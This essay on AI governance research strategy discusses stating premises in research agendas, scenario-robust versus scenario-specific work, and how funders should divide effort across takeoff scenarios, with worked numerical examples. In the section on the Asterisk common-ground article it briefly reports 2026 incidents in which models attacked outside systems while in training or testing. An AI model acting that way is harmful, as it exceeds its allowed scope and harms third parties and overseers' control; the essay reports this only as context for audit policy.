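The third line borrows from a forum post, *Some questions that I have about AI and the overall strategic situation*, which follows each question with the reason for asking it. For example, it asks whether, for some reason, fully automated AI research would fail to produce vastly superhuman AI within two years, because progress that fast would severely limit which safety methods and policies could work in time.

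Anthropic's question about a fire drill could look like this in the new form. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Line | "How do we run a 'fire drill' for an intelligence explosion?" |
|---|---|
| Assumption | By the end of 2030, AI does nearly all the research at a leading company, which then makes three years of progress (at the 2024 rate) in six months |
| Probability | 10–40%, as of January 2027 |
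| Projects | A script for the exercise; a list of who may order what; one researcher for four months |
| Value if it fails | About 40%: the list would help in other AI emergencies, but the script would not |
| What would change the plan | Auditors report at the end of 2027. If research is twice as fast as in January, run the exercise within a month, finished or not. If AI does most of the work but research is no faster, rewrite the script around a slower crisis |

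The probability is the product of two others. The first is the chance that AI does nearly all the research by 2030, taken here as 20–80%. The low end is Ord's figure for transformative AI within five years, which is a higher bar, and the high end is a guess at what someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would say. The second is MacAskill and Moorhouse's 50% chance that progress then accelerates. The resulting range of 10–40% is probably a little too high, because progress could accelerate without reaching three years' worth in six months.

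Suppose the exercise is worth 10 points if the assumption holds and 4 if it doesn't, and the researcher's best alternative is worth 5 either way. The exercise is the better choice if the assumption has more than about a 17% chance of holding. Most of the range is above that, and at the low end she would lose only 0.4 points, so she can go ahead without settling who is right about timelines. If the exercise were worth nothing when the assumption failed, the probability would have to be above 50%, and she should choose the alternative. The fourth line can therefore matter more than the second.

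Barnett and Scher could write one form for each assumption in their appendix and list the questions that depend on it. Many questions share an assumption, so this would be more practical than filling in 400 forms.

### Objections

The most common complaint about putting numbers on assumptions is that the numbers would be falsely precise. Narayanan and Kapoor think probabilities of AI risk have no sound basis, and *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* starts from the claim that neither AI experts nor forecasting methods make reliable predictions. The post recommends comparing strategies across several plausible futures, as a complement to forecasting.

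But scenarios can't replace the second line of the form. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, builds five scenarios from six major uncertainties and warns that the real future will contain elements of all five. No single scenario is therefore likely to come true as written, so it makes more sense to attach a probability to one of the uncertainties. A wide range reflects how little anyone knows, and the fire drill shows that it can be enough to make a choice.

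Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) describes anchoring, in which people base every later estimate on the first one and never go back to check it, especially if they plan around a single scenario. Writing "10–40%" in an agenda could anchor a whole team. It would help to calculate the break-even probability first, and then have several people write down their own estimates before anyone compares them. The range will still influence later readers, so it needs a date.

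Stating a premise can also drive readers away. An official who would read about emergency plans may stop at the word "extinction", and a ministry may not want to appear to endorse a forecast. Chan and colleagues probably could not have assembled such a varied group of authors if everyone had to agree on one probability. But they could have published the range of the authors' estimates anonymously, so that readers would know whether the group thought an explosion was likely or only worth preparing for.

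Leaving assumptions unstated also loses readers. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that many scholars opposed California's AI safety bill because its justification was unconvincing to anyone who rejected its "unstated premises". Researchers can give such readers a reason to continue by explaining how useful the work would be if its premise were false. GO-Science's approach is a good compromise for a ministry because officials can test a policy against a scenario without claiming to believe it.

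Definitions are a harder problem. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers are divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible, and defines the term in more than one way. In one definition, AI builds better AI, faster each time, so capabilities grow exponentially. Another, from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, concerns whether investing in better thinking accelerates the returns on that investment. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage, and many measures of AI have grown that way for years. Two researchers could therefore both put the probability of an intelligence explosion at 60%, when one means that the present trend will continue and the other means that growth will become faster than the trend.

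Replacing the label with something measurable, as in the first line of the form, removes most of this confusion, but not disagreement about what causes what. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, treats self-improving AI as a central point of dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor. In AI as Normal Technology, they reply that it isn't central for them, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the technology, and better technical design can't remove them. They add that nobody should doubt their view because of a technical breakthrough or adopt it because of a disappointing model. Alexander would learn a great deal from an agreed measurement of research speed, but it would barely affect Narayanan and Kapoor's plans, so each side has to name the observation that would change its own view.

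"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is easy to score. The persuasion prediction first needs a definition of acting against one's own interests, since it is unclear whether someone who gives money to charity after talking to a chatbot has done so.

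Finally, researchers may not notice some of their assumptions, and they can't report those on a form. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that few people had spelled out their view before because those who hold it see it as the default. They also think that people who use the word "superintelligence" no longer notice the assumptions behind it.

As a partial remedy, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing a plausible story in which the policy makes things better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone is following their incentives. For example, a law that makes AI developers liable for harm could be tested in the AI 2027 scenario, where a company must decide whether to keep using a system it doesn't trust while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit has little effect on that decision. Anyone who still favours the law has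 found an assumption behind their support, perhaps that the main danger is misuse and that courts will have time to act.

The method itself assumes that people follow their incentives, and a reader objected that this fails for leaders who act on ego or whim. The AI Futures Project also concedes that a detailed story can make its author too confident, and that people overrate the likelihood of events they can easily imagine. A team would probably find more of its premises by asking an opponent to list them than through any exercise it does alone. Barnett and Scher's appendix, which drew on such conversations, has the longest list of premises in the six works.

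### Does stating premises improve research?

The only direct evidence that stating premises improves a research agenda is one anecdote. While writing a scenario in which the US and China agree to pause AI development, the AI Futures Project noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology that mostly didn't exist. It added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story, and changed its current policy priorities to match. Stating premises should lead to changes like this, but the account comes from people who recommend the method, and nobody knows whether the new priorities are better.

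The EU's AI Act gives some indirect support for the idea that a visible premise is easier to criticize. Critics attacked the draft's premise about intended purpose within four months, but lawmakers took more than two years to correct it.

No controlled comparison seems to exist, but a funder could run one. It could ask a random half of its applicants to fill in the five lines, then count how many changed their projects. Two years later, outsiders who don't know which applicants filled in the form could judge which work had been useful. With a few dozen applicants, the study could detect only a large effect. Even without that evidence, a form that takes a day out of a four-month project is worth using if it makes the work a little over 1% more valuable.

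## Does work that suits every scenario achieve less?

A research director may want to fund the projects that assume least, and some recent advice supports that choice. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) notes that leading experts disagree about how fast AI will progress and what governments should do about it, and concludes that policymakers should make resilience their central goal. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the US should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

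Some people object that work chosen to suit every scenario achieves little. They assume that the largest gains are in particular scenarios, that work everyone accepts is chosen because people agree on it, not because it is important, and that others will do such work anyway.

### Gains that depend on the scenario

The claim about the largest gains is true almost by definition. Someone who knows which scenario is coming can design a project for it, and a general-purpose project will rarely do better in that scenario. In the imaginary choice between emergency plans (A), institutions for slow adoption (B), and reporting and government expertise (C), A scores 10 points to C's 5 in a fast takeoff, and B scores 8 to C's 5 in a slow one.

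But the team has to choose before it knows the scenario. At even odds, it can expect 5.5 points from A and 5 from C, so it gives up half a point by choosing C. The loss would be four points if the team had perfect foresight, because it would then average 9. The loss also grows as the team becomes more confident. If it gives a fast takeoff a 90% chance, it can expect 9.1 points from A and gives up 4.1 by choosing C. So this part of the objection should persuade people who are confident about takeoff speed, but hardly anyone else.

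This objection has more force against a strategy that rules something out. Frelinger and Mueller leave restrictions on the pace of AI out of theirs. If an early intelligence explosion would produce AI that nobody could control, slowing it down might be worth more than every other measure combined, so the omission favors some scenarios over others. They also want the US to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military forces, and a rival might respond by building up its own.

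### Valuable in every scenario, or acceptable to everyone

Suppose two officials have to agree on a project. One is sure that takeoff will be fast and the other is sure it will be slow. Both can accept C, which each expects to achieve at least half as much as their favourite. Both can also accept project D, a joint declaration that companies should develop AI responsibly, which is worth 1 point in either scenario. They would probably accept D more readily, because it doesn't require anyone to change anything. Their agreement therefore doesn't distinguish C from D. To tell them apart, someone has to ask each official what the project would achieve and what they would give up to get it.

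The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an *incompletely theorized agreement* when people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Countries with very different moral traditions adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way. Such an agreement makes sense when a decision can't wait and the underlying argument won't end soon, and both conditions seem to hold for AI. Someone worried about online fraud and someone worried about an AI takeover can both want researchers to consider misuse before they publish a model.

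Experts who agree on policy may also have more influence, since officials can easily dismiss a divided field as a set of interest groups. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences concentrated on concrete policy goals and built links with Soviet colleagues, and they helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. This is only weak evidence, though, because it is a single success picked with hindsight.

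People who agree on a policy without discussing their reasons don't know where their agreement stops, so it may break down when AI changes. They may also stop arguing too early, when further discussion might have led both sides to prefer another policy. The worst result is agreement on something vague, such as a principle that developers should act responsibly. Unlike a rule that a product must pass three named safety tests, this principle commits nobody to anything, and it lets everyone avoid the argument about what "responsibly" means.

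*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper by Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), is somewhat vulnerable to this problem. They want to turn a polarised argument into concrete strategies, and propose two prerequisites for benefiting from AI, each dependent on the other. People need an ecosystem in which they live alongside AI and keep meaningful agency, and a global security architecture stable enough to let them build it.

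*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026) introduces a Chinese version of the paper, prepared at Fudan University, and highlights the paper's claim that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose the power to decide its own future. That is a reasonable place to start a negotiation, but both governments could sign a statement to that effect and still disagree about whether American inspectors may enter a Chinese data centre. The two prerequisites are goals, and until someone attaches measures to them, they are closer to D than to C.

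### Where rival forecasters agree

A better test is Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, from November 2025. Its authors include Narayanan and Kapoor, as well as Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind AI 2027. The article came from a two-day CSET workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then wrote a first draft, which the others revised until it represented their views.

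Both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until *strong AGI* exists, and that things would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They then list policies they consider sensible in any future.

| Agreed policy | Would it change what anyone does? |
|---|---|
| Fund research on aligning AI, and develop controls that work even if alignment fails | Partly, since the two sides would spend very different amounts |
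| Give current AI no autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions | Yes, once someone defines "autonomous control" |
| Require transparency and independent audits, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers | Yes |
| Build technical expertise in government | Yes, if governments pay for it |
| Welcome the spread of AI through the economy | Hardly at all |
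| Watch for a secret intelligence explosion, and get information out of companies quickly | Yes |

The transparency policy is the most specific. Both teams want auditors to evaluate a system regularly during training as well as at the end. That detail looks well chosen given the incidents of 2026, in which models attacked outside systems while still in training or testing.

The agreement about a secret intelligence explosion is the best evidence that people can agree on something important, even when it matters most in a scenario some of them think unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold back AI that improves itself, though they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. Like the other team, they want the public to learn quickly about capability trends, safety incidents, and the methods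 companies use to control their models. They want this information for other reasons as well, so they give up little by supporting the policy.

The ban on autonomous control could be just as substantial. The teams count technology companies among the things AI shouldn't control, while OpenAI and Anthropic have said they plan to automate their own research. Taken literally, the policy might stop them from automating it fully. But it applies only to current AI, and the AI 2027 team can imagine handing over important decisions once someone has rigorously shown that a system is safe. Much would depend on who decides when a system has met that standard.

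Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with the AI 2027 team that alignment research is worth funding, but not on how much it matters. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this requires no scientific breakthrough and doesn't even seem particularly hard. They would regard alignment research as a useful extra. AI 2027 predicts that other controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so its team would regard alignment research as possibly the most important thing a funder could spend money on.

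The policy on spreading AI through the economy is the closest to project D. The teams say they don't recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible", which leaves a position few people would dispute. They suggest that defenders could use AI against cyberattacks but propose no measure to bring this about.

So at least three of the six policies are substantial, and a fourth would be if governments funded it. That is a good result for people who disagree about whether AI is about to transform the world. But the list leaves out the policies each side hopes for most, because each could do harm in the scenario the other side expects. It contains no pause, treaty or licensing scheme, which someone who fears an early intelligence explosion might want. It also doesn't promote competition or open models, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour if AI is a normal technology.

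The shared forecasts also went out of date quickly. In the Asterisk article, everyone agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 team agreed "only barely", with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, Lifland and his colleagues thought AI of roughly that ability had about an even chance of arriving before 2028, and they wanted an industry-wide pause. The agreed policies don't depend on the abandoned forecast, and someone who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 has even more reason to want audits during training. But those policies are now a smaller part of what that person thinks governments should do.

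The teams also agreed to keep working on measures that would show which of their two futures is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early-warning system for when agents cross the capability thresholds needed to transform particular fields. Both teams would need such a system, because Narayanan and Kapoor think capability is necessary but not always enough for a large effect on society, while the other team expects it to be decisive. This work is fully robust because either side could learn from the results that it is wrong.

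### Will others do the work anyway?

If everyone wants audits and government expertise, a small research group might reasonably leave them to others. But in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that even the "easy" policies will be a huge challenge in practice. They add that if governments can't manage these, there is little hope for the more radical measures that people worried about imminent superintelligence want.

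Agreement between the two camps does not always win a policy enough support. The American testing centre was weakened in 2026, only months after both camps had agreed that governments needed technical expertise. Some agreed policies have attracted enough support, however. Britain expanded its institute, and the EU and three US states have passed transparency laws.

A policy that everyone accepts can still be no one's priority. In the example with two officials, the one who expects a fast takeoff will use her limited influence to push for A, and her colleague will use his to push for B. Both would vote for C, but neither will draft it. Researchers should therefore count how many people are working on a policy and ignore how many endorse it.

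The number of organisations working on a policy may differ a great deal from one part of it to another. Plenty already make the general case for transparency, but far fewer seem to be working out what an auditor should measure halfway through a training run, or what "autonomous control" of a data centre means. A group that wants to do robust work without duplicating others should probably look for questions like these, where people agree on the policy but haven't settled the details.

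### Dividing a whole field's effort

A field with hundreds of researchers can pursue A, B and C at once, so it is more useful to ask how much of each it needs. If returns are constant, so that half the effort always produces half the benefit, C alone does at least as well as an even split between A and B in every scenario.

Constant returns are unlikely in a large field, though, because the first people to work on a topic usually answer the most useful questions. Suppose instead that:

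payoff = payoff with all the effort × √(share of the effort)

A quarter of the effort then earns half the payoff, and the comparison changes.

| Division of effort | Constant returns: fast / slow | Square-root returns: fast / slow |
|---|---|---|
| All on C | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| Half on A, half on B | 5 / 4.5 | 7.1 / 6.4 |
| A third on each | 5 / 4.7 | 8.7 / 8.1 |

If payoff grows with the square root of effort, a field that does only robust work gets the worst result in both scenarios. A field that makes only the two bets does better, and one that does all three kinds of work does best. The two bets beat robust work alone in both scenarios whenever doubling the effort on a project multiplies its payoff by less than 1.8. With square-root returns, doubling the effort multiplies the payoff by about 1.4.

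The formula needs to be used carefully because it shows a gain from any split. If the field renamed half of C as a new project, its payoff would appear to rise by 41%. The gain is real only if each project has its own supply of easy, valuable questions. Emergency plans and institutions for slow adoption probably meet this condition, since they concern different officials and laws, but two reports on the same reporting rule don't.

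Under square-root returns, the best share for each project is proportional to the square of its expected value. The best shares therefore depend on the probability of a fast takeoff, but C's share depends on it much less than the shares of the two bets do. The shares below are rounded.

| Probability of a fast takeoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 64% | 31% |
| 50% | 42% | 22% | 35% |
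| 90% | 76% | 1% | 23% |

Between the top and bottom rows, A's share rises from almost nothing to three quarters, while C's stays between 23% and 36%. People who disagree completely about takeoff could therefore agree that roughly a quarter to a third of the field's effort should go to robust work, and argue only about the rest.

This result depends on how quickly returns diminish. If doubling the effort multiplied the payoff by 1.74 instead of 1.4, C should still get 34% at even odds, but only 14% if a fast takeoff had a 10% chance and 5% if it had a 90% chance. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly returns diminish in governance research, so the square root is a guess, which is plausible for a topic that already employs dozens of people but poor for one that employs only two.

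In the same model, suppose governments and other organisations put into C an amount of effort equal to 10% of the field's total. At even odds with square-root returns, the share of its own effort that the field puts into C should then fall from 35% to 29%. It should fall to zero only if the outside contribution exceeds about 54% of the field's total effort. The worry that others will do robust work anyway is therefore a good reason to do somewhat less of it, but not to stop unless the outside help is very large.

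### Who should hedge?

A field can divide its work among many topics, but a single researcher should usually concentrate on one. Suppose she needs two months to learn a topic before she can contribute anything. In a year she can spend ten productive months on one topic, but only six if she divides the year among three. Her projects may also be useless until she finishes them, since a minister can't use a third of a statute. For both reasons, the returns on her time in a topic increase before they diminish.

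This is the main argument for a view that many people in the field share, that individuals should specialise and funders should spread their money across scenarios. An individual would also find it exhausting to plan for every possible date. It is more practical for her to decide that her part must be ready by, say, 2029, and leave other dates to other people. An adviser to a minister or an employee of an AI company can affect what happens in the next two years, while a student mostly can't, so they might reasonably prepare for different scenarios even if they agreed on every probability.

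A specialist doesn't have to believe her scenario is the most likely one. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance might still do the most good by writing emergency plans, if few people are writing them. It would be good for researchers to say this openly, because someone who thinks her job depends on a fast takeoff will find it hard to judge the evidence against one fairly.

Funders can cover several scenarios by paying each specialist to do one thing well. The field as a whole should be spread across scenarios, but that doesn't mean every funder's grants should be. Suppose other donors already spend 70 units on scenario A, 10 on B and 10 on C, and a new funder has 10 units. At even odds with square-root returns, she should give about 8.3 to C, 1.7 to B and nothing to A. An even split would put a third of her money into A, where it is least needed. Forethought's advice that funders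 should concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035 is compatible with this, provided other people are preparing for earlier dates.

If an organisation specialises in one scenario, its staff can learn from one another and officials will know what to consult it about, but all of their work loses value if that scenario doesn't happen. One with ten researchers could keep two on another scenario. Their output would be modest, but they would notice when the other eight had stopped questioning their assumptions.

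In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against hedging by planning for something halfway between the competing views. They think their view and that of AI 2027 rest on such different accounts of how technology affects society that mixing them risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". A single plan built on both might suit a world that neither side expects. A funder avoids the problem by paying for two coherent plans that contradict each other, because only one of them needs to be useful.

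Spreading money across projects doesn't protect a funder from the ones that do harm. If one grant helps to release the weights of a dangerous model, another grant for plans to contain it doesn't undo the release. The people who apply to run the riskiest projects are also likely to be unusually confident in their premises, so a funder who judges probabilities by listening to applicants will get a distorted picture. And if ten funders consider the same risky project separately, it will go ahead as soon as the most optimistic one agrees, even if the other nine were right to refuse. Funders should share their reasons for rejecting such projects and be slow to overrule each other.

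### When specialists share a mistake

Dividing the work fails if all the specialists make the same mistake. Suppose a funder supports three projects, each with a 20% chance of failing because its premise is false. All three fail less than 1% of the time if their premises are independent, but 20% of the time if they share the same premise. The average number of successes is the same in both cases, so a funder who looks only at expected value won't see the difference.

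A set of grants can look diverse because it covers both fast and slow takeoffs, and still depend on one assumption about something else. The three imaginary projects might look like this:

| Project | Takeoff it suits | Depends on a government that acts on evidence? | Depends on companies selling their best models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: emergency plans | Fast | Yes | No |
| B: institutions for slow adoption | Slow | Yes | Yes |
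| C: reporting and government expertise | Either | Yes | Only if the rules ignore internal use |

All three projects are at risk of failing if the government ignores what its experts find, as the US government largely did in the summer of 2026. This includes C, which is robust only to differences in takeoff speed. Spreading the field's effort in the proportions calculated above would not protect against this, because that calculation included only one source of uncertainty.

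Specialists will find this hard to notice because they read the same forecasts, apply to the same few funders and often know each other. Someone who works on emergency plans also has little reason to check what people working on slow adoption assume about ministers. A funder could check by asking every applicant to list the assumptions behind a project, then adding up, for each assumption, how much of her budget would be wasted if it were false. Other funders would need to see the totals, since an assumption behind a tenth of her grants might be behind most grants in the field.

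If a funder found that nearly all her projects depended on a cooperative government, she could move some money to work that doesn't need one, such as a procedure that an AI company's board could adopt for stopping a training run. She might accept a somewhat lower expected value for that project on its own, because it could still succeed if all the others failed.
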